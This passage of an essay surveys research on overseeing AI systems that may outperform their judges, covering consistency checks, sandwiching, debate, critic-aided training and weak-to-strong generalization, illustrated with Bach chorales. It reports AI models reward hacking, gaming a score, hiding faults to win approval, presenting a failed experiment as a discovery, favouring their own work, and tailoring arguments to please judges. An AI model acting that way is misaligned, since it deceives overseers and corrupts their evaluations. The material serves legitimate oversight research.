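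Specialists can be sure that a proof is right without understanding it. Henry Yuen proved part of a theorem about quantum games in 2016, and OpenAI's model later proved the stronger version. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the new proof starts where his paper left off and gets past the limits of his strategy, but that he will need time to digest it. This is close to an ideal case of a machine extending an expert's work, because Yuen could identify what was new and didn't have to rely on his own judgment to know it was correct. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

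A correct proof can still be unimportant or inelegant. Lean can verify a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 as well as one of the local smoothing conjecture. Mathematicians had valued that conjecture for decades, and two other famous conjectures follow from it, which is some evidence of its importance regardless of who solved it. The evidence is weaker for some other problems. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI's results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models chose those 500. Judgments of elegance are only opinions, which Lean can't check. When OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in May 2026, experts called its method "clever" and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

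### Predicting which ideas will work

Some judgments can't be checked when people make them but can be checked later. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers, removed the results, and counted the method that had done better on most of the benchmarks as the winner. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each of which included an idea from after its training data ended.

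For comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs on language models. Five specialists each spent about nine minutes on a pair, and the majority's choice counted as their answer. The experts were right 48.9% of the time and the model 64.4%. Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the results raised the human score to only 60%.

The model got 29 pairs right and the experts got 22. If the two scores came from separate samples, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the study is only moderate evidence that the model beats experts. It is better evidence that experts find the task very hard. They agreed with their own majority 75.1% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected from five people tossing coins.

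Wen and colleagues also report that untuned models did no better than guessing. But they marked a model wrong if its answer changed when the order of the two ideas was swapped. Random guessing each time would score 25% under this rule, so the untuned GPT-4.1's score of about 52% may reflect some ability.

The most demanding trial used unpublished ideas, about half of them from an AI system. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Each pair compared a new idea with an established method, and the fine-tuned model picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas failed, always choosing the established method would also have scored well, so the model needs to beat that rule too.

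A similar test could apply to critics' judgment. Critics and a model could each predict which of two new string quartets more ensembles will still be playing in ten years. Somebody could count the performances, but the count would partly reflect publicity, and a model trained on past successes might learn to predict the publicity. In AI research, a method can likewise get the best score on every benchmark and be of little use to anyone.

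### Which artistic claims have such a check

| Claim | Check from outside | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can restore missing passages | Hide surviving passages and compare | Whether another passage would be better |
| The canon works as its rules require | Compare the notes with the rules | Whether it is worth hearing |
| The play uses no word later than 1674 | Search dated texts | Whether Molière would have used those words |
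| The model's strange chords follow a pattern | Teach musicians and test them on new examples | Whether the pattern is any good |
| This version of the comedy gets more laughs | Perform both and count | Whether it is the better comedy |
| The master would have written this ending | None, unless the ending turns up | Nearly everything |
| The work is better than the master's best | None | Everything except what judges prefer |

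Music has a few discoveries that are hard to make and easy to check. Bach's *The Art of Fugue* breaks off in a fugue with three themes, none of which is the main theme of the collection. In 1881 the scholar Gustav Nottebohm noticed that the main theme fits together with all three. Anyone who can read music can write out the four lines and see that they fit. This is good evidence that Bach meant to combine them, since four themes are unlikely to fit so well by accident. It doesn't show how he would have led up to the combination, and composers who have since finished the fugue have done so in different ways.

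People could check a claim that a model had surpassed Bach if the model's makers stated it narrowly enough. For example, they might claim that the model had written a theme that works in canon with itself at more intervals than any of Bach's themes. A program could count the intervals for the model's theme and for Bach's under the same rules of counterpoint. A higher count would establish that the model had outdone Bach at that task, but musicians would still have to decide whether its canons were better music.

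## Methods for judging a system stronger than its judges

AI researchers also have to assess work that nobody can check, a problem they call *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a common definition, "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us" at most of the skills a task needs. Researchers usually test their methods on questions with known answers, which they hide from the judges. The same paper found no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production, so nearly all the evidence comes from experiments.

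### Consistency checks

A judge can sometimes prove that a model has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one figure is wrong. Fluri and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure. They pick a rule that the right answers must obey, whatever those answers are, then ask the model related questions and look for answers that break the rule.

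They tried it on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and its rating should not move under any of these changes:

| Change | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board with no pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
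| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Exchange White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but a few were extreme. In one position, rotating or reflecting the board changed the estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points. At least one of the two estimates must have been wrong by 34.5 points or more, although the test doesn't identify which. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but gave Black no chance after that move was played. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

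Fluri and colleagues also tested language models that are now long out of date. GPT-4 seriously contradicted itself on 11% of forecasting questions when they also asked the opposite question, and on 59% of the sets that tested Bayes' rule. Telling it to consider each question together with its opposite cut the first figure to 3%. With that instruction, it failed on 18 of 104 reworded questions instead of 13. The increase could be chance, but there was no sign that reducing one kind of contradiction reduced the others.

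In law, nobody can find out whether a suspect who stayed in jail would have offended again. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions in which the record was better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to a suspect but would have granted it to the same person with a worse record. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its answer, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

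Suppose a critic, human or machine, ranks a model's chorale above one of Bach's. Researchers could test the critic by playing the two pieces in the opposite order, transposing both down a semitone, or exchanging the composers' names. If the critic reads scores, researchers could also replace a half note with two tied quarter notes, which sound the same. Following the human rights test, they could make that change in the bar the critic cited to justify the verdict. They could also copy the bail test by adding an obvious blunder to the winning chorale and checking whether its rating goes up.

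Some of these rules are less strict than the rules of chess. A listener with absolute pitch may honestly prefer a piece in its original key, and the composer's name is irrelevant only if the question is about the notes. Names do affect judgments, though, and readers' judgments changed when researchers swapped the labels on Queneau's and GPT-4's texts. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that AI judges' scores also shift when a label attributes a text to the judge itself or to another model.

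A critic whose verdicts are perfectly consistent may still be wrong about every pair. Suppose a critic compares 100 pairs of chorales in both orders and changes the verdict on 30 of them. If one chorale in each pair really is better, 30 of the 200 verdicts must be wrong, so the critic is right at most 85% of the time. If the critic is also wrong about the other 70 pairs, that figure falls to 15%. A critic who always preferred the longer piece would never change a verdict, even if the longer piece were always worse.

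Human experts do badly on similar checks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had separate committees review the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Choosing papers at random would have done worse, since the conference rejects most submissions, but this is still a low standard for an AI critic to beat.

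### Sandwiching

Consistency checks can expose a bad judge but can't improve one. *Sandwiching* tests whether help from an AI model can make up for a judge's lack of expertise. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes it, non-experts who couldn't do or judge the task alone supervise a capable model, using the method under test. Experts take part only at the end, to score the result. The method works if the non-experts do nearly as well as experts would have in their place.

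The experiment with Greek inscriptions had a similar design, except that answers were checked against the hidden letters instead of by a final expert. Historians who used Ithaca's suggestions beat both their own unaided score and the model's. The comparison with the model's score is needed because users can improve greatly and still do worse than the model alone. If a model is right 80% of the time and its users reach 75%, they would have done better to accept its every answer.

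People who know that a model is usually right struggle to outperform it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examined judges working with an AI system that was correct most of the time. In one version, the judges first had to consider the system's arguments for both possible answers. The paper concludes that meaningfully helping such judges is not trivial. People tend to look for reasons to agree with the answer they already have.

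Sandwiching is hard to apply to a disputed chorale because it needs experts who are better than the judges, and nobody is an established expert on music better than Bach's. Researchers could instead use a tradition that the judges don't know. They might ask church organists to rank pieces of Javanese gamelan music with an AI model's help, then compare the rankings with those of leading Javanese musicians. A close match would show that people can learn to judge merits outside their training. But the model would have been trained on what gamelan experts have written, and no such writing would exist about a kind of music it had just invented.

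### Debate

In a *debate*, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Irving and others proposed this in 2018, assuming that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer that may be wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early experiments. In 2022, short debates about the contents of long texts didn't make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but the judges may have gained mainly because the debaters quoted useful passages to them. When the judges could see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer directly. Debate is therefore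 less promising for a dispute over a chorale, where the judge normally has the whole score.

More recent results with human judges are better. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people assessed disputed factual claims on subjects such as COVID-19 more accurately after debate than after consultancy. The advantage was largest, at 15.2%, for people who started with mainstream beliefs.

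Carro's team recruited 507 people and chose technical subjects that few of them would know, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

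Those debate figures are consistent with 92 judges, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 at the end. The improvement is probably real, but the final score is not clearly better than chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%. Many judges began with a false belief about the subject, so the debates may have done little more than correct it.

Weighted voting raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But when panels of similar judges discussed a case, members of a correct minority gave up their answer more often than members of a mistaken minority adopted the right one. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. A panel of similar musicians might therefore lead the one member who understands a new chorale to give up a correct judgment.

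AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments on programming and logic problems, one model proposed a solution and another criticised it. In three of five pairings of strong debaters with a weaker judge, the critic improved the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections rather than just noting them. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism brought no more improvement.

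Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues say that it remains untested in areas such as creative writing. Their condition is also hard to apply to art, because nobody can measure whether an AI critic judges new music better than an organist does. Researchers could instead insert subtle faults into Bach's chorales and test whether the critic finds more of them than the organist. If it did, its opinion on faults would be worth considering, but the test would not show whether it could recognise a new merit.

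In a debate over the model's chorale, one side would argue that it is an advance on Bach and the other that it is a failure. The organisers could require every claim to refer to particular notes, so that the organist could check it against the score. But the two sides might agree about every note, and the organist would still have to decide alone whether the piece was any good.

### Training with a critic

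Debate can also change how a model learns. A model trained on a judge's scores may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, much as the story-writing model exploited its fixed list of criteria. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure the model's performance.

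With the judge alone, its approval of the model's solutions kept rising after their accuracy had begun to fall. Adding a critic, which was rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is modest. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers who don't have the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

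In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits also stop a critic from explaining a difficult point properly. A convincing case for a strange chorale, for example, might well take more than 150 words.

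### Weak-to-strong training

A further possibility is that a strong model could learn from a weak judge and end up judging better than its teacher. Burns and co-authors tested this in 2023, in an experiment they called *weak-to-strong generalization*. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the steps. Researchers first train a small model on correct answers. They use its answers, mistakes included, to train a large model. They then train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could have done. The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

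PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

A performance gap recovered (PGR) score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the gap when its only teacher was a GPT-2-level model.

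This is surprising, since the training rewards the student for copying its teacher. The usual explanation is that the strong model has already learned a great deal about the task, and the labels mainly determine which parts of that knowledge it uses. The teacher's errors are also harder to copy than its correct answers if the errors follow no simple pattern. To discourage the student from copying those errors, Burns and co-authors also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions. The chess models that outplayed the humans they learned from benefited from scattered errors too, but they had no outside knowledge to draw on.

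In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods on a pair of small open models and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic reports that the copies also found unexpected ways to game the score. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production.

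Someone could try the same thing with music by having first-year students compare pairs of chorales and training a strong model on their choices. Suppose the students agree with Bach specialists on 65% of pairs, the model they trained agrees on 74%, and a model trained by the specialists agrees on 80%. The PGR would be 9/15, or 0.6. This would be good evidence that the model can learn from the students without copying all their mistakes.

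The next step would be to use the specialists as the weak teachers. If the resulting model disagreed with them about a strange chorale, it might have avoided their mistakes, or it might be wrong. Nobody could calculate a PGR, because there would be no answers better than the specialists' to put in the formula. The method also would not remove a mistake that all the specialists share, such as distrust of a certain dissonance, because a consistent mistake is one of the easiest things for the model to learn.

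### Persuasive errors

Kenton and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and others, in which training on human approval could produce convincing but factually flawed answers. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a panel approves 90% of good chorales and 20% of bad ones, and 70% of a model's chorales are good. The panel approves 69 in every 100, of which 6 are bad. The model then learns to make its faults harder to notice, and the panel approves 60% of its bad chorales. Approval rises to 81 in 100, which the model's makers would report as progress if they judged by approval alone. But the model writes no more good chorales than before, and 18 of the approved ones are now bad.

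One way to check whether a model is improving or only learning to please the panel used in training is to have a second, slower and more careful panel judge its work, and to keep that panel's judgments out of training. If the first panel's approval rises while the second's doesn't, the model has probably learned to please the first. The comparison fails if the work misleads both panels in the same way.

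### Whether AI judges favour their own work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's own work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average and did worst on open-ended tasks that call for judgment. In a small but direct failure to learn a style from examples, Claude Fable 5.1 was given many samples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, where a human designer had made a clean one.

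In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. The models also preferred their own output to human work that Epoch's staff judged better. It could be argued that the models noticed merits the staff missed, but that is hard to believe of some of the mistakes. In the October tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models in an experiment too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing, and it then presented this as a discovery about the models.

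Other studies suggest that self-preference is real but easy to overestimate. A model that can't solve a problem may approve its own wrong answer because it can't detect the error, and it might approve another model's wrong answer just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing how each judge judged its own answers with how it judged those of a similarly capable model. On one set of mathematics problems, the apparent self-preference fell by almost 99% on average. On a broader test of knowledge, 7 of 11 models still favoured their own answers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse.

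*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges ranked their own medical answers higher than other judges ranked the same answers. It also notes that a judge may sometimes prefer its own answer because the answer is good, which can't be ruled out without doctors' ratings for comparison. Experts can't provide comparable ratings for music that is supposed to be beyond them. A sensible precaution is to use judges from companies other than the one whose model wrote the chorale, though models that learned from much of the same text may also share tastes.

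### AI critics and human critics

A judge can be useful without delivering a verdict. Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists spent 469 hours deciding whether each one was correct, mattered, and came with enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

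The rules of the comparison probably helped the AI. The researchers limited each model to five criticisms, while human reviews averaged nearly nine, and a longer list usually includes more minor points. But the AI was compared with whichever human did best on each paper. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best humans. The AI reviewers often didn't know the conventions of a narrow field, lost track of long papers, or exaggerated small faults.

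No human reviewer had mentioned about a quarter of the AI's criticisms, so the AI can point experts to things they would otherwise miss. But different AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for different human reviewers. Agreement among three AI reviewers is therefore likely to be weaker evidence than agreement among three humans.

This method would suit a disputed chorale quite well. AI models and musicians would each list particular merits and faults, and other musicians would rate every item without knowing who wrote it. The raters could verify a claim that two voices move in parallel fifths. Whether the fifths spoil the piece is a matter of opinion, but the raters would at least be disagreeing about a specific feature of the music.

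Overall marks from AI are less trustworthy, particularly for outstanding work. The University of Cambridge (2026) reports a test of three AI systems on more than 750 psychology essays. The systems matched the examiners' broad grade between 35% and 65% of the time. They marked the best essays too low and the worst too high, and were oversensitive to features of the language. Any unreliable marker tends to give extreme work marks closer to the middle, so the systems may not have been penalising originality. Either way, a system that marks like this would give too little credit to work that surpasses a master.

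### Questions of taste

Consistency checks depend least on agreed facts, because they don't use a correct answer. If there is no fact about which chorale is better, a critic who reverses the ranking when the chorales are presented in a different order hasn't necessarily made an error, but the verdict depended on something other than the music. Sandwiching and weak-to-strong training both need an agreed standard to score the results. If half the specialists love the new chorale and half hate it, researchers would have to choose a side before they could calculate a score, and a high score would mean only that the judge had learned that side's taste.

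When a question has no right answer, a debate can show which side persuades the judge but not whether the judge is right. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions of this kind. Before each debate, they described a judge whose opinions conflicted with the model's own view, then let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the side that would suit the judge. They were more persuasive when defending what they had said they believed, but another AI model rated their arguments for the opposite view as better written and more relevant. Speaking second was also an advantage.

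An AI critic who knew that a judge loved rich harmony would probably praise the new chorale for its harmony, whatever it would otherwise have said. Researchers could repeat the debate before a judge who prefers strict counterpoint and compare the arguments. If the critic praised the chorale to one judge and attacked it to the other, they would know to ignore both speeches.
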